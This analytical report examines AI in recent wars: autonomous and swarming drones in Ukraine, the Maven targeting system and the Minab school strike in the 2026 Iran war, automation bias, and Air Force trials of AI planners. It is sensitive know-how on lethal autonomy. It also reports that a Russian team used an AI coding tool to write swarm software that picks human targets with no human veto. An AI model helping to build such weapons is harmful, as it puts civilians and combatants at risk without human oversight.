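All this depends on communications links, which can be lost to a provider's restrictions as well as to jamming. In November 2026 a change of settings that restricted Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

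### The assault near Kharkiv

The best-known robot attack of the war was also remote-controlled. In *"Software-Defined Warfare" Has Arrived*, Petraeus told MacAlpine that it was the "first-ever completely remotely operated offensive."

In late 2024 the commander of the Khartiia Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, asked his drone units whether they could organise an all-drone assault within a week. The target was a fortified Russian position by a forest near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) describes the operation, drawing on interviews with the brigade's officers. One of them, call sign "Mathematician", did not expect it to work, and his superiors half expected to hear that the Russians had wiped out the force early on.

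The planners set routes, checkpoints and communication channels. They tested every machine's movements on physical mock-ups and computer models, and the crews rehearsed the attack three times, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*. They worried most that the Russians would see the ground robots approaching. Several carried large explosive charges, and one early hit might have set off the rest. The crews moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack.

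Fewer than 100 soldiers, including planners and support staff, launched about 30 drones. Some ground robots carried machine guns, and others were meant to drive up to a target and explode. Small explosive drones, one drone with an assault rifle, and large copters that dropped bombs flew above them, while reconnaissance drones filmed everything. Each machine had its own pilot, and the pilots worked from different places and watched a shared video feed. The brigade will not say how the pilots talked to each other, but its spokesman said that managing the radio frequencies took meticulous planning, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*.

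The attack took an hour or two. Air and ground drones arrived together, and the brigade says it intercepted Russian troops panicking over the radio. The Russians answered with mortars and drones but destroyed nothing. One exploding robot got stuck in mud on its way to the target, and a gun turret got stuck on its way back. Infantry then moved in and secured the position, which Ukrainian troops still held two months later.

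The first attack put no soldiers in the line of fire, but it didn't save much labour. It took a hundred people for 30 machines, or about three people per machine, which is the bottom of the range of three to six that CSIS gives for an ordinary drone strike. The brigade's officers told UNITED24 Media that they needed better coordination between ground and air drones and better management of communications. People did all of that work at Lyptsi, whereas a swarm would do it for itself.

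Nearly everything known about the assault comes from the brigade's announcements, its video and its officers' interviews. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, attributed the news to a brigade spokesperson in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) and gave no date for the attack. The basic story is believable, partly because the officers admit what went wrong. The brigade's figure of 140 to 150 Russian soldiers killed or wounded needs more care because it covers the unit's whole advance from early December, not just this attack.

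Ukraine has apparently repeated the idea on a similar scale. In November 2026, Russian sources described an attack by 28 armed ground robots near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Nobody can count the robots as an autonomous formation without knowing how many pilots steered them.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

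NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a small drone towards a car that a colleague was driving. He selected the car on his monitor, and a red flash showed that the software had locked on. Then he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The manufacturer, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, says the software takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model.

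Partial autonomy has become ordinary in the war in Ukraine. A Slovak volunteer who flew explosive drones for Ukraine in the winter of 2024–25 came home disillusioned because jamming defeated so many of them. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI guidance has since largely solved that problem. It spread through the small short-range drones in 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing ones in 2026. Since the spring, the larger drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

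"Everywhere" is probably too strong. Scharre (2026), a specialist on autonomous weapons, writes that many Ukrainian drones can cover the last several hundred metres alone, but that most drones are still remotely piloted or do only simple things automatically, such as flying home when the link fails. Ukraine also has long-range drones that navigate up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images, but this doesn't involve deciding what to attack.

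The most useful performance figures come from Kirichenko, who writes that AI raised the accuracy of small explosive drones from 30–50% to around 80%. At those rates, an army would need 1.25 drones for each hit instead of two to 3.3, or 38–63% fewer. That is a big improvement for an army that buys drones by the million, but it is far smaller than the one claimed by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, who told NPR that an advantage in AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". The 80% figure is best treated as a rough guide, because better crews may well get the better drones, in which case AI would not account for all of the improvement.

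None of these drones counts towards Petraeus's claim about single weapons, because a person picks the target. They also remove much of the pressure to let drones pick their own targets, since the army already gets most of the benefit of autonomy.

### Drones that choose their own target

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that his drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones in what he called "Terminator mode" searched an area and attacked what they found, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". His company has not repeated the test.

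If his description is right, these drones did what the claim about single weapons requires, though only in a trial. But the account rests on his word, and he makes drones. Kyiv has not confirmed it and has reason not to, because officially it fields no weapon that picks and attacks targets without a human. Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones sent back no video, so someone else or another drone would have had to establish what they hit. Hauschild gives the number of dead as unknown. The test plausibly happened, but nobody outside Ukraine can say how well it went. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only for the last step.

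Better evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it, and *The New York Times* published their findings in August (summarised in Meduza's *NYT*, 2026). The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Inside the wreckage was a small commercial computer with no encryption, so the investigators could look at its stored images of the terrain. They said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

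They concluded from this that a person had chosen the petrol station before launch and the software chose what to hit once the drone got there. According to The Insider, the software was looking for propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building next to the station and blew up nearby. The headlines about an AI drone that killed three civilians are accurate, but the software didn't target those people, who died because the drone missed.

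The reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers inside, which is much more evidence than anyone has for the test near Chasiv Yar. They did not publish pictures of the drone that killed the three people, and the interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainians, who are at war with the drone's makers. But the physical evidence supports the main point even if one distrusts the officials, because a drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna cannot have had a pilot on a radio link during the attack. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

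The strike is a borderline case for the claim about single weapons. A person chose the petrol station, so the drone resembles a missile with unusually capable guidance in its last few seconds. Other Russian designs may be more autonomous. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. The same article lists the Geran-4, a 2026 model that detects and strikes targets by itself.

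CSIS experts Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that handles everything from the route to the strike by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first statement is more careful and fits better with the evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia has been testing its AI drones since May.

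Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that its armed forces are also testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reported, with no deaths known so far. His account matters more than Kokhanovskyy's story because he ran the ministry.

The most recent reports are from December. Kryzhanivska reported on 5 December that Russia had struck Kyiv three days earlier with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. "Guidance" may mean only that the drones navigated without satellites. Some Russian designs can also choose a target without an operator, but the report does not establish that these ones did. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia is using the city as a test range. He points to some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones that it sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, although such drones do better at night. He thinks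 Russia wants to calibrate the cameras and collect footage of the results. That would explain the timing, but so would a wish to frighten people during the working day, which he also mentions.

Both armies are trying out weapons that pick their own targets, and at least one army has killed people with them. Routine use by the end of 2030 would not require a breakthrough. The war supports this claim better than the other claims about weapons.

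### Flying together and working together

Reports from Ukraine often use the word "swarm" for any group of drones in the air at once, whether or not the drones coordinate.

The absence of radio signals is part of the evidence that the six drones over Zaporizhzhia had no pilots, but it also means that they were not communicating with each other by radio. They could in principle have coordinated by tracking one another visually, but more likely somebody launched six drones at the same place. Small Wars Journal calls Kokhanovskyy's ten drones a "small swarm", but nothing in its account shows that they divided the targets among themselves.

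The clearest case of software coordinating several drones at the front is a system for delivering cargo. On 6 November 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described its use by the Da Vinci Wolves battalion. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans a route for each drone so that they don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each one by hand for the final minutes. The ministry said the battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but didn't say how many deliveries it made or how many drones one person can handle.

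For most of the flight, this system doesn't need one pilot per drone, a constraint Petraeus told the House of Lords he expects to disappear. But the software plans for the group and the drones follow that plan, so if one detects something new, the others don't rearrange themselves. This is a modest step towards his claim about groups of machines, since the drones aren't attacking moving targets.

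Petraeus is warning about something much bigger, "swarms for which we presently possess no adequate defense", as he put it in the Lords, according to the UK Defence Journal. He told Hauschild that defenders can currently take down 90% of drones and that whoever gets swarms first "will have made a leap forward". Hauschild also cited CSIS, which said in 2025 that swarming was at the stage of "small-scale experiments" and that nobody had yet developed drones that communicate, decide and adapt together. A Ukrainian defence source, also cited by Hauschild, said that large AI swarms were not currently achievable.

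These statements don't strictly conflict. Petraeus says there is no defence against a weapon that, according to the other two, doesn't exist yet. His claim is therefore a prediction about fighting that hasn't happened. The first swarms will probably be small and clumsy, which will give defenders a chance to practise against them.

The numbers behind his warning also depend less on swarming than he implies. Suppose defenders can shoot down 90 of every 100 drones but have only 300 interceptors. If 100 drones attack, ten get through. If 1,000 attack, at least 700 get through, even if each drone flies independently. Cheap drones that need no pilot would be enough for that. Coordination would make the attack more efficient, for example by stopping fifty drones from hitting the same truck, but the defenders' worst problem, a shortage of interceptors, would exist without it.

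Observers disagree about whether swarming has arrived. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, credits Ukraine with combining air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to retake territory. Scharre, writing in June 2026, still put intelligent swarms in the future. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes Ukraine's better position partly to drones but much more to the way its forces now combine them with infantry and artillery. The assault at Lyptsi, where robots cleared the way and soldiers held the ground, fits that view.

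Software for drone swarms has become easier to get. According to DroneXL, the AI company Anthropic says a freelance Russian team used the company's coding tool to write programs for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones would pick targets, including people, with no human veto. Making such a program work over a battlefield is much harder than writing it, and the report does not show that anyone has used it in combat.

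### The software that links sensors, targets and units

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them, and it grew as units asked for more. According to Bondar and Mande, it now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, electronic-warfare sensors and allied intelligence. Civilians can add sightings through a chatbot. Soldiers use Delta to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, send messages and watch live video that AI helps to analyse. Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone, and nobody could keep track of them without a common system.

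Russian military theorists have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow is hurrying to build an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that civilians developed to give front-line troops what they wanted. Russia has in effect shelved a grander command system it had worked on for twenty years.

Delta would help at almost every stage of the attack on the howitzer in the wood. It would display the reconnaissance drone's video, AI might mark the gun barrel, and the map would show which drones were close enough to strike. Afterward, Delta would store the video confirming the hit. But a commander would still decide whether to attack, and a pilot would still fly the drone or at least choose the target.

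Petraeus's claim about a command network goes beyond what the war has shown so far. Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over decisions from detection to the choice of weapon "eventually", and in another passage "soon". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, NPR reported. Because he was warning of a danger, his date carries little weight as a forecast.

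The history of Delta and Glaz/Groza is also evidence against the idea of one central command that directs every weapon. Both succeeded because they gave small units a better view, and their builders were not trying to let a general control everything. However, Delta already holds much of what an automatic system would need: where the targets are, which drones are free and how earlier strikes turned out. Adding software that proposes which drone should strike which target would be a fairly small technical step, but commanders and governments would have to decide whether to let it send the order.

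### What combat does not measure

Combat shows whether a drone works under jamming more convincingly than any trial on a test range. Russian forces try hard to jam Ukrainian drones, but the drones still set convoys on fire far behind the front. The drones in Zaporizhzhia reached the right petrol station with no link that anyone could have jammed.

The war is a much worse test of how often these weapons go wrong. A hit rate of 80% measures how often a drone strikes the target a person chose. A weapon that chooses its own targets can also choose the wrong one, and nobody has published a rate for that error. Hauschild reports that the software can tell civilians from soldiers, but gives no figure for how often it fails.

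Small tests can't establish how often a system picks the wrong target. Even if all ten of Kokhanovskyy's drones hit only soldiers, a system that picks the wrong target a quarter of the time would get ten right in a row about once in 18 attempts. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, an army would need about 300 strikes without a mistake, and somebody would have to check each one. If machines had chosen every target in September's count, a 1% error rate would have meant more than 300 mistakes that month.

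The public record also overrepresents successes. Ukraine rewards its units with points for confirmed hits, so crews have a strong reason to upload footage of hits and little reason to upload footage of a drone that found no target before its battery died. Kokhanovskyy and Azhnyuk both sell drones, so they have an interest in publicising successes too. Ukrainian officials publicise what Russia's drones do and say much less about their own.

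Outsiders tend to hear only about failures that leave wreckage in a city. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with no data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky because some of the drones failed to explode and the Russians had not encrypted the computer, though they can easily do so on future drones.

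## AI targeting by US forces in the 2026 Iran war

Delta shows Ukrainian commanders where the enemy is and which drones are available, but people match the drones to the targets. American forces fighting Iran used software that also recommends targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. Their campaign has come closest so far to the command network Petraeus described. It also included an attack on a school, which has become the main case in the debate over how much a human decision adds when software has prepared it.

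The software, the Maven Smart System, came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Maven's biggest test has been Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

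### How Maven takes a target from detection to strike

The table shows how Maven would process the howitzer in the wood if it faced an American force instead of a Ukrainian brigade. The steps are those CSIS describes from Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's documents.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Merges drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map; image recognition finds the gun and draws a yellow box around it | Nothing yet |
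| Labelling | Labels the object as artillery | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Selection | Shows friendly forces and civilians in the area | Selects the gun as a target |
| Comparing weapons | Proposes aircraft, drones or launchers and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Order | Passes the order on | Orders the strike |
| Checking the result | Displays new video of the wood | Judges whether the strike destroyed the gun |

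A person acts at every step after detection. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets in Iran and choose the weapons. That fits the table, but it doesn't show how often anyone rejected a recommendation.

Each targeting decision now takes far less work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The system is meant to save labour, but it also means that far fewer people see each target and might notice a mistake.

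The software ranks ways of hitting a target that somebody has already selected. If the target is a howitzer in a wood, a rocket launcher might be able to hit it in two minutes, a drone in four and a jet in nine. The rockets rank first on time alone, but if a farmhouse stands beside the wood, the drone's smaller warhead might be the better choice. Maven's map can show civilians, but a ranking based on time, distance and fuel doesn't account for the farmhouse, so the operator has to consider it. The list might also omit options that don't use a weapon, such as waiting a day or asking for another photograph.

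Maven also contains language models, which answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. In Iran the model was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times's account fits better with CSIS's description, in which image recognition finds objects and the language model helps people interpret them.

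### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is an average of about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. On the first day, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, an average of more than one every 87 seconds.

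Officers could have spent more than four minutes deciding on each target, because several teams can work on different targets at the same time. If thirty targeting teams (an invented number) had worked around the clock, each could have spent an average of about two hours on each of its targets over the whole campaign, and 43 minutes on the first day.

Some of the targeting work also came before the war. The school that US forces hit on the first day was reportedly on a target list, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. An officer could approve a listed target in seconds if analysts had already studied it for months. But a building's use can change after it is listed, and the last check before launch may be short. Assessing that check would require knowing how long an officer spent on each file before approving the strike, which the average pace doesn't show.

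The count itself is a little uncertain, because Kane and Chaudhry describe the same 13,000 as strikes. If that is correct, the number of separate decisions could be much lower, since one target may take several strikes.

Estimates of how much Maven sped up targeting also vary. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If US forces reached a third or even half of this pace in 2003, the tenfold gain must refer to something other than pace, such as the output of each analyst. The number of aircraft and missiles, which Maven doesn't change, also limits the pace.

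James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and linked the rise to the war. But Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months. At that rate, it would have had about 50,000 in January and about 127,000 by late September. The war may have sustained the growth, but these figures don't show that it sped up the growth.

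### Staff work and Agent Network

Some of those users do not work on targeting. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists in its operations centre during the war. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One app picked out incoming State Department cables that affected the command's bases and flight routes. Another let the commander ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours, and summarised movements and delays in about 15 seconds. That summary used to take four or five people hours.

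This is some of the best evidence for Petraeus's claim about AI staff officers, because the headquarters is much larger than a brigade and the operations were real. But the work may not count as a staff task carried from start to finish. The morning summary is close to a chatbot that summarises documents on request, which the test excludes. The cable reader comes closer to qualifying, since it monitored incoming messages and wrote its own reports. Neither drafted or compared plans, which is the harder work that trials of AI planners examine. The command's own data chief supplied the figures, which don't include the summary's error rate.

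In June 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a project that aims to bring AI agents into targeting. According to the announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project runs on Palantir's technology, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software that coordinates the agents.

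The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. "Select" has a narrow meaning here, because agents can still limit which options a commander sees. If agents find forty developments overnight and show a commander only the five they rate most important, the commander chooses among those five, and nobody reviews the other thirty-five, which may include the one that mattered.

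An agent that watches the data, spots a howitzer and drafts three ways to deal with it would be doing the job of an AI staff officer. It would meet the test for staff work if a headquarters came to rely on it in real operations. Most of the benefits described in the Agent Network announcement are still in the future. The project's partners are the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, so it is not evidence of what Central Command did in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had published nothing on their status.

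Neither Maven nor Agent Network meets the test for a command network, because a person has to order each strike. Maven comes close. Its software already has the target, the ranked weapons and a way to pass on the order, so for a simple target an engineer would mainly have to remove the person's click. Commanders and governments would decide whether to do that. The Pentagon has at least tried to keep the option open. CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude and the removal of contract terms that restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

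### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts reach about 175.

The UN mission concluded that the United States carried out the strike and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe it was the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the mission based its war crimes finding on two airstrikes, which together killed at least 178 civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need, and the finding concerns responsibility for the attack, not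 what the software contributed.

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened its own inquiry in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. The New York Times wrote that month that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools had caused the mistake. The Pentagon had not published the results by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. Public information about AI's part in the strike therefore comes largely from unnamed people, some of them describing an unpublished review.

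Their accounts agree that the basic error was in US records, which still listed the school as military. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Walls had separated the two by 2017 at the latest, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The school also had its own website, Air Force Times reported. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report.

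People, not image recognition software, had classified the school's site as a naval base years earlier, and the classification went out of date. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven then recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team of these specialists from ten to one.

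In July, CNN's sources described a nearly opposite failure. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Bloomberg's account, people relied on software that showed no warning. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in different software from Maven, or if the people who saw them were not the people who trusted Maven.

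An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people alone. It pointed out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

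Some public claims go beyond this evidence. Erfan, who writes a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, claims in his headline that the Pentagon is blaming AI, but his article lists reliance on AI as one of three failures, along with old intelligence and the staff cuts. Others have raised reasonable questions about AI's role but haven't reported findings on it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* called for investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each stage.

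The strike also bears on Petraeus and Flanagan's argument from machine speed. Their case for letting machines act without approval depends on targets that appear briefly and enemies who shoot back. But the school was a fixed target, and the United States chose the day the war began. The time pressure came from an order for a very large opening attack, which required staff to get through a long list of targets. Spending another hour on this one would have done the attackers almost no harm.

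### What human approval is worth

Nobody with knowledge of the case has said that software ordered the strike on the school. Admiral Cooper, who has promised that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Petraeus said in New Delhi that he also believed a person made the decision. They are very probably right, which makes the case uncomfortable for anyone who treats human approval as the safeguard. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

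The value of approval depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose 1% (again an invented figure) of the 13,000 targets were wrong, or 130 targets. An approver who caught 90% of them would let 13 through. At the 60 to 80% acceptance rate that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite for wrong recommendations, 78 to 104 would go through. Even a careful approver would let all 130 through if the mistakes were in a database and the approver checked the targets only against that database.

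Psychologists have run experiments on automation bias since the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flying task, some with the help of a computer that monitored the gauges. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out a problem that the gauges showed, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Students also followed the computer's wrong advice when gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

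A follow-up, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), tested two possible remedies. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the computer's wrong advice, but no better at noticing what it had missed. Adding a second person helped with neither problem. In another experiment the same year, people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of these errors.

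In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI could therefore make matters worse if it leads an officer who distrusted AI to trust it too much.

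None of these experiments tested officers choosing targets in a war. Officers have more training and far more at stake than students or members of the public, but they also have less time and a commander waiting. The experiments are better evidence that the bias exists and is hard to train away than of how large it is in a headquarters. Experience with one model may also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that this leaves less time for testing. They add that operators may instead bypass a system whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

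If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, staff failed to notice something the software had missed, which is the kind of error that training did not reduce. Palantir has since changed the software, and Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people overlooked, according to Erfan. This would probably help in a case like Minab, where the contradictory evidence already existed. But it also gives staff more reason to expect Maven to catch mistakes, so they may check less themselves.

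If CNN's account is right, another warning would do little good, because officials went ahead despite the warnings they had. A lock would work better, like the expiring confirmations in the coastal-defence simulation by Borghoff and colleagues. A targeting system could apply the same rule to buildings over a longer period, and block any order against a site that nobody had checked against new imagery in the past year.

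Such a rule would depend more on staff than on technology. Checking the first day's thousand targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. The ten specialists Central Command used to have could have finished in about two working days, but the one who remained would have needed about a month.

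## Experiments with AI as a military planner

Maven ranks weapons for a target that somebody has already selected. Much of a staff's work comes earlier, when officers decide what an operation should achieve and draft several ways to achieve it. Since 2025 the US armed forces have tested whether software can do this drafting. In the best-known experiment, the Air Force reported that a program produced workable plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes and got fewer than half of theirs right. The program was faster, but the gain in quality is much harder to judge because the experiment suited the software better than the people.

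### The Air Force trials at Nellis

The trials are part of a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A training squadron called the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, which has an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, hosts the series. In each 2025 sprint, software developers had a week or two to build a tool to help with one task in battle management, the work of directing aircraft, ships and sensors during a fight.

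The second sprint was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and an in-house Air Force team took part. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute.

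Most of this advantage disappears if someone checks the results. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each of the ten options, the whole job takes a little over five minutes, which is three times faster than the human staff. The software also produces ten options where the staff produced three, so it is still well worth having.

The AI's plans need checking. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that not all of them were viable. The errors were subtle, like choosing a sensor that doesn't suit the weather. He expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future", but told Blumenstein (2025), in *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*, that more time for coding and testing would produce fewer invalid plans.

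The official account was more positive than the general's, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force public affairs writer Deb Henley wrote that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, she wrote, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right if the people also made many mistakes.

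Henley also reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No officer will read 300 plans for one airstrike, so in practice officers will read only the few that the software ranks highest.

The well-known figures comparing AI with human planners come from the third sprint, in September 2025. Seven teams again supplied tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. They had to plan an airstrike, find new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged, gather intelligence on a strange electronic signal, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software drafted courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People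 typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

### What "viable" means

In the damaged-base problem, twelve jets are in the air when a missile craters their runway. A plan has to send each jet to an airfield it can reach with its remaining fuel, arrange a tanker for any that can't reach one, and make sure that the new airfields have room and the right weapons. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of aircraft. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that a plan is "viable" essentially if it could work within constraints like these.

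The viability score measures whether a plan is possible, but a possible plan can still be bad. For the brigade on the river, attacking the howitzer now and waiting a day are both viable if the drones have enough battery. The commander's difficulty is choosing between them, and the score doesn't measure how well anyone does that. Henley's article also doesn't explain who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

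The comparison is between the best tool and people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but the published figures don't allow either.

The human planners also worked under difficult conditions. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but knew little about ships, satellites or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They didn't have their usual classified networks and data.

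Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it once the timed task began. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This advantage would matter in a real headquarters, where officers are also tired, rushed and sometimes new to the job. But the 48% comes from people doing an unfamiliar task from memory, and experienced planners on their own equipment would probably do better.

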